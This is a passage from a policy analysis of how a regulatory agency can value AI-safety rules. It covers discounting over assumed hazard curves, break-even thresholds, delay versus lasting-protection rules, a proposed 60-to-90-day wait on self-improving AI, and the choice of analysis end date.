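The hazard curve has a much larger effect if the measures remove a fixed share of the risk. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is 5.4% of the 1.85% risk. If the same 17% risk were spread over a century in which the hazard doubled every ten years, the first decade's risk would be 0.018%, and removing 5.4% of it would be worth about $6 billion. If the hazard halved every ten years, removing the same share would be worth about $3.1 trillion. The measures cost $400 billion, so their benefits would exceed their cost under the second curve but not the first. Shulman and Thornley avoid this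 dependence on the curve by estimating the reduction in percentage points, but a reader who expects little danger this decade will not accept that the measures could remove 0.1 percentage points of risk.

A third valuation uses the same definition of catastrophe as the hazard tables here. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies Shulman and Thornley's method to forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It takes the superforecasters' median risks from AI, assumes that a catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of people, and values each American life at $7 million with a 3% discount rate. A 1% relative reduction in the risk is then worth $0.2 billion by 2030, $8.4 billion by 2050 and $5.9 billion by 2100.

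The last two figures cannot both be correct values for the same cut. A cut that lasts until 2100 includes the cut up to 2050, so it should be worth at least as much. The figure falls because the calculation places every averted death at the end of the period. Between 2050 and 2100, the forecast risk nearly triples, but the discount factor drops from 0.44 to 0.10. The post acknowledges this placement makes the values too low and warns against adding together the figures for different dates.

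Using the hazards implied by the superforecasters' answers for all three dates fixes the problem. The value by 2050 rises from $8.4 billion to about $11 billion, and the value by 2100 rises from $5.9 billion to about $20 billion. These increases come entirely from changing the assumption about when deaths occur within each period, since the forecasts are the same.

The post also divides the $8.4 billion by 28 years to get about $300 million a year, and calls this naive. Because the $8.4 billion is a present value, the equivalent level annual payment at a 3% discount rate is higher, about $450 million. An agency that wants an annual figure for its summary table should use the level payment.

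### How high the hazard would have to be

In a break-even analysis, the agency treats the hazard rate as unknown and calculates how high it would have to be for the rule's benefits to equal its costs. The 2003 circular recommends this kind of threshold analysis when an agency cannot quantify an important benefit.

If the rule costs C a year and the hazard is constant, the benefit in each year is about λ × s × L. Setting that equal to C gives:

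break-even hazard = C ÷ (s × L)

The discount factor cancels because it applies equally to each year's benefit and cost, and at low hazard rates the survival probability is close enough to 1 to ignore. For the example rule, the break-even hazard rate is $2 billion ÷ (0.1 × $10 trillion) = 0.2% a year, or one chance in 500. With the $231 trillion harm, the rate is 0.0087% a year, or about one chance in 11,500.

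An agency can compare these thresholds with any forecast, and a skeptic can use them without accepting any of the forecasts. LEAP's unconditional medians imply a hazard of 0.075% a year up to 2030 and 0.086% from then to 2050. At these hazards, the rule fails with the smaller harm but passes by a wide margin with the larger one. With the rapid-progress hazards, it passes in both cases.

An October 2025 report from RAND, a policy research organization, applies this reasoning to AI. Its summary describes a cost-benefit logic for working out what must be true for prevention, mitigation and response to be worth their costs. This approach suits AI policy because it produces a set of conditions that people with very different views of the danger can examine. Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026) describes a study that uses break-even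 analysis to test whether a major national investment in AI trustworthiness research could be justified under a range of assumptions.

The break-even hazard also depends on the rule's other benefits. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026), another RAND publication, argues that damaging but survivable AI incidents may become a regular part of life. It cites scenarios from Jackson and David Frelinger (2025) with costs ranging from millions of dollars to billions or more. Many such incidents could add up to a very large loss without any catastrophe. If the example rule prevented $1 billion of this damage each year, preventing catastrophes would have to cover only the other $1 billion of its cost. The break-even hazard would fall from 0.2% to 0.1% a year, and the rule would pass under the constant hazard of 0.142%.

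Agencies can use insurance claims and incident records to estimate ordinary damage, so the benefit of preventing it is much easier to defend than the other benefits. They should count this benefit first, then calculate the break-even hazard on the remaining cost.

Break-even analysis lets an agency avoid endorsing a probability, but the agency must still estimate the harm and the share of risk the rule removes, and an error in either moves the threshold in proportion. If the rule removed a hundredth of the risk instead of a tenth, the break-even hazard at the $231 trillion harm would be 0.087% a year, almost exactly the LEAP experts' unconditional rate. The federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that it run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This could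 give an agency a more defensible value for the harm, L, but the agency would still have to judge what share of the risk a rule removes.

The timing of the rule also matters when the hazard varies over time. The halving curve stays above 0.2% a year until late 2045, so the rule is worth its cost in nearly every year of the window. The doubling curve does not reach 0.2% until 2082. An agency that accepted the doubling curve would have a case for waiting, provided it could still act in time and waiting did not make the rule less effective.

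It is tempting to state the threshold as a probability by 2100, because that is the form in which most people have heard the forecasts. Doing so brings the whole problem back. At a 3% discount rate and the $10 trillion harm, the rule breaks even at these forecasts for 2100:

| Hazard curve | Break-even forecast for 2100 |
|---|---|
| Halves every ten years | 4.9% |
| LEAP rapid-progress steps, scaled up or down | 9.4% |
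| Constant | 14% |
| Doubles every ten years | 91% |

A claim that the rule's benefits exceed its costs if the risk by 2100 is above 14% would therefore hold only under a constant hazard. A threshold for the yearly hazard during the window, or for the total risk by the end of 2046, depends much less on the shape of the hazard curve.

An agency also cannot choose between two rules by comparing their thresholds. Suppose a stricter rule costs $6 billion a year and removes a fifth of the risk of the $10 trillion harm. Its break-even hazard is 0.3% a year, higher than the weaker rule's 0.2%. If the true hazard is 0.5%, the stricter rule is still better, with a net benefit of about $4 billion a year compared with about $3 billion for the weaker one. At a hazard of 0.35%, the weaker rule is better, with a net benefit of $1.5 billion a year compared with $1 billion. The two are equal at 0.4%, so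 the agency doesn't need a full hazard curve to choose between them, but it does need to forecast whether the hazard is above or below 0.4%.

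## How a rule changes the hazard, and when the analysis ends

The example rule cuts the hazard by a tenth in every year from 2027 to 2046, and the benefit table includes no benefits after that. An actual rule might postpone the danger, or produce safety methods that keep working after the rule lapses. These effects can look almost the same over a twenty-year window but lead to very different risks by 2100.

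### Cutting, delaying and permanently lowering the hazard

A rule with a proportional effect removes a share s of the hazard while it is in force:

λ_rule(t) = (1 − s) × λ(t)

Mandatory testing that catches one dangerous model in ten would cut the annual hazard by 10% while the rule is in force. If the forecast is a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and the rule stays in force all century, the cumulative hazard falls from 0.105 to 0.095 and the probability falls to 9.05%. If Congress repeals the rule, the annual hazard returns to its old level.

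A rule with a delaying effect moves the whole curve d years later:

λ_rule(t) = λ(t − d)

The value of a delay depends on the slope of the hazard curve. If the hazard doubles every ten years, a three-year delay lowers it by 19% in every year. If the hazard is constant, the delay changes nothing, because the shifted curve is the same as the original. If the hazard halves every ten years, the delay raises it by 23% in every year, because the protections that were reducing it also arrive later.

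A rule with a permanent effect lowers the hazard through knowledge or institutions that outlast it:

λ_rule(t) = e^(−K(t)) × λ(t)

K(t) is the protection built up by time t, measured on the same scale as the stock of safety knowledge in Gan's model. It grows while the rule is working and does not fall afterwards. If a rule paid for ten years of research and each year added 0.0105 to K, the hazard would be a tenth lower from 2037 onward, even if the funding then stopped.

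### What happens at the end of the window

Suppose the whole 10% risk comes from one dangerous transition in 2045, and a rule postpones the transition to 2048 without making it safer. The risk by 2100 is still 10%, so the rule's benefit is that the expected loss comes three years later. With the $10 trillion harm and a 3% discount rate, that delay is worth $48 billion. In an analysis that ends in 2046, the rule appears to remove all of the risk, which would be worth $570 billion. Ending the analysis in 2046 overstates the benefit almost twelvefold at a 3% discount rate and more than fivefold at 7%.

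It is just as easy to understate a rule's benefit by ending the analysis too early. If the transition is due in 2048 with or without the rule, and the rule halves its danger, the benefit is $261 billion at a 3% discount rate, but an analysis that ends in 2046 shows none.

Few forecasters would put all of the risk in one year, but the problem remains when the dates are spread out. The table uses the arrival model with the LEAP experts' AGI dates, ten dangerous years after arrival and a total risk of 10% by 2100. It shows how many percentage points of risk three rules avoid by different end dates:

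| Rule | By end of 2046 | By 2056 | By 2066 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a tenth of the hazard, lapses after 2046 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Delays AGI by one year | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Builds knowledge over ten years that removes a tenth for good | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

In the twenty-year window, the three rules look about equally good. By 2100, the lasting protection has avoided thirteen times as much risk as the delay. Even the delay's remaining 0.07 points appear only because the analysis stops at 2100, since the delay has moved that risk to later years.

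### Why slowing down can raise or lower the risk

These calculations assume that a delay leaves the danger of the transition itself unchanged. Whether it does depends on the mix of state hazard (from operating AI) and step hazard (from advancing it). If nobody learns anything along the way, the cumulative hazard of a transition is:

H = state hazard per year × years + step hazard

For example, a two-year transition with a state hazard of 0.01 a year and a total step hazard of 0.04 has a cumulative hazard of 0.06. Stretching it over four years raises this to 0.08, because the world spends twice as long with dangerous systems and still takes every step. The slower transition is safer only if people use the extra time to cut its cumulative hazard by more than a quarter.

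Gan finds the same pattern in a more detailed model. One rule in the model sets minimum shares of a lab's computing power for customers and for safety research. This cuts the share left for capability research from 50% to 7.7% and lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 30. If safety research produces nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

A pause can lower the risk even when nobody learns anything from it. In the same model, again assuming that safety research is unproductive, a lab that pauses for the first twelve months and gives all its compute to customers lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. Its compute keeps growing during the pause, so it later moves through the most dangerous capability levels faster. The faster passage removes 0.201 from the cumulative hazard, while waiting adds only 0.028 because the first model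 is not very dangerous. If the pause starts after month 12.8, waiting adds more hazard than the faster passage removes.

This result depends on each step being equally dangerous at any speed. If rushed development makes each step riskier, a lab that catches up quickly after a pause could add risk. Opponents of pauses call this the overhang problem.

### Gan's twelve-month pause

Safety research changes the balance, and Gan gives a simple expression for how much. For a short pause, after which the lab continues at its old pace, the hazard saved per month is:

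m × A − w

In the expression mA − w, m is the protection that a month of research adds, A is the cumulative hazard remaining, and w is the monthly hazard of running the current model without advancing. At the start of the takeoff period, with the usual 5% of compute going to safety, the value is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It falls as the lab advances, because less hazard remains and the current model is more dangerous to keep running, and it turns negative at month 15.9.

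A twelve-month pause at the start then cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. A year of research multiplies all later hazard by 0.356, which reduces the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting adds 0.018, bringing the total to 0.511, which corresponds to a 40% chance of catastrophe.

Gan fitted the productivity of safety research to the 40%, assuming that the AI Futures Project's risk cap works like a twelve-month pause, so the drop from 75% to 40% is not evidence that a year's pause nearly halves the risk. If research were half as productive and the full-speed risk were still 75%, the same formula would give a 57% risk with the pause. If research produced nothing and compute stayed constant, the pause would raise the risk slightly, to just under 76%.

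The best time to pause is also uncertain. With the fitted productivity, Gan finds it best to pause immediately. But if research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff period, and half of the early knowledge stops being useful, the best time to start is month 9.2. For a pause that also moves capability researchers' compute to safety, waiting until then lowers the risk from 30% to 27%.

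### A 60-to-90-day wait as a delay rule

Lawmakers already have a concrete proposal for a delay. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing capability gains so that risk prevention has time to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. A company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

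Research continues with the older models during the wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got that estimate for superintelligence by running the proposal through the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. The delay is short because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, projects that a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates are far below the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

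The value an agency assigns to a 126-day delay could depend heavily on when it expects the danger. If the whole 10% risk came with a transition at the end of 2030, the delay would avoid none of it by 2046 and would be worth about $9 billion, entirely from discounting at 3%. If the transition were due at the end of 2046, the same delay would push it past the end of the analysis and appear to be worth $554 billion. With LEAP's spread of AGI dates, the delay avoids 0.08 percentage points of risk by 2046 and 0.02 by 2100.

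Any larger benefit would come from how companies use the delay. At Gan's fitted productivity, 126 days of safety research would remove about 30% of the hazard that followed. The proposal bars a new model only from capability work, so a company could presumably use the model for safety research in the meantime. But the delay builds up over the takeoff period, when some of the hazard has already passed, so 30% is probably too high even if Gan's productivity estimate is right.

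Gan also models a rule of this type, with a much longer lag of 21 months. The rule slows research most when capability is rising fastest, so it adds time late in the takeoff period, when state hazard is highest. If safety research produces nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points. Across ten assumptions about how safety research might work, the effect ranges from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall. A lag of two or three months would presumably have a smaller effect, but whether it would raise or lower the risk is just as uncertain.

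A rule shifts the hazard curve only by as long as it delays the first dangerous system anywhere. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A US rule that held American companies back for longer than that might not delay the hazard at all.

The agency must also subtract the delay that companies would cause without the rule. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait and postponed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. If every leading company would adopt that wait voluntarily, a 60-day rule would add 89 days of delay instead of 126.

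### Regulation that forecasters already expect

Survey forecasts also reflect some expected government action, and the baseline must exclude the part that comes from the agency's own rule. The median LEAP expert put the chance that a major government would restrict a first release on safety grounds at 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models two days after the survey closed. The suspension did not count as a restriction on first release, because the models were already public. But it would be hard to argue that forecasters should have assumed no intervention.

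If q(t) is the chance that the rule is in force in year t and e is the share of the hazard it removes, the forecast hazard and the baseline are related by:

forecast hazard = baseline hazard × (1 − q(t) × e)

The LEAP answers concern any restriction on a release, so they are only a proxy for q. If we use them for q and the rule removes half of the hazard, the baseline hazard is 1.14 times the forecast hazard in 2028, 1.33 times in 2030 and 1.6 times in 2034. If the rule removes only a tenth, the 2034 ratio is 1.08. An agency that uses the raw forecast therefore undervalues strong rules the most. It may also conclude that the hazard declines naturally over time, when part of the decline comes from regulation that forecasters expected.

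A survey could avoid this correction by asking forecasters to estimate the risk if the agency does not issue the rule. The Forecasting Research Institute has experimented with conditional questions about AI since 2022, and LEAP already asks for risk estimates under different rates of AI progress. The condition should exclude only the rule under analysis, because the baseline could still include European restrictions, state laws and voluntary delays.

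The wording needs care, because governments are more likely to act when AI looks dangerous. Forecasters told that no rule was issued may infer that AI turned out to be fairly safe. Suppose rapid progress has a 25% chance and brings a 4% risk over the window if there is no rule, while slow progress brings 0.8%. Suppose also that the government would issue the rule with 80% probability in the rapid world and 40% in the slow one:

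| Question | Chance of rapid progress | Window risk |
|---|---|---|
| What is the risk if we learn that no rule was issued? | 10% | 1.1% |
| What is the risk if something unrelated to AI blocks the rule? | 25% | 1.6% |

The agency needs the second answer. It could ask forecasters to estimate the risk if a court struck down the rule on procedural grounds, which would not be evidence about how dangerous AI is. It could then ask the same forecasters to estimate the risk with the rule in place, and use the difference as a direct estimate of the rule's effect.

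### Choosing the end date

An agency can reduce the truncation problem by extending the analysis, adding a terminal value for everything after 2046, or showing results for several end dates.

A longer analysis period works well when the dates are fairly certain. Ending in 2050 would be enough to correct the 2045 example. When the dates are spread out, a longer period helps less. In the table of three rules, extending the analysis to 2066 captures 70% of the risk that lasting protection avoids by 2100, but it still counts 0.17 points of risk as avoided when the delay only postpones them. Extending it to 2100 would require predicting a rule's effects in the 2090s, which is difficult.

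A terminal value is a single number for a rule's effects after the analysis window ends. If the example rule stayed in force forever against a constant hazard of 0.142% a year, its benefits after 2046 would have a present value of $24.4 billion at 3%, more than the $20.9 billion inside the window, and $5.0 billion at 7%. The agency would also have to count the later costs, which at $2 billion a year have a present value of $36.9 billion at 3%, so extending this rule lowers its net benefit. A rule whose later benefits come from knowledge that is free to use would not have these costs.

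For a pure delay, the terminal value is negative. In the 2045 example it is −$522 billion, the expected loss that the rule moved to 2048. Adding it to the $570 billion benefit inside the window gives the correct $48 billion. An agency that adds terminal values only for lasting benefits would stop understating those benefits but would still overstate the benefit of delays. The method's weakness is that a single uncertain number, based on the least predictable years, can outweigh the rest of the analysis.

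Reporting results for several end dates avoids this, but it doesn't give the agency a single figure for its summary. The end date also affects estimated costs. In Gan's model, under one policy that devotes all spare compute to safety, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years but all of it over two years, because they receive nothing until month 30.

The best default for an AI rule is to analyze it over several end dates. The agency could show cumulative benefits and costs through 2046, 2066 and 2100, and state how much of the avoided risk returns after each date. It should choose the dates before calculating the results, because moving the end date from 2046 to 2048 can erase more than nine-tenths of a delay rule's apparent benefit.
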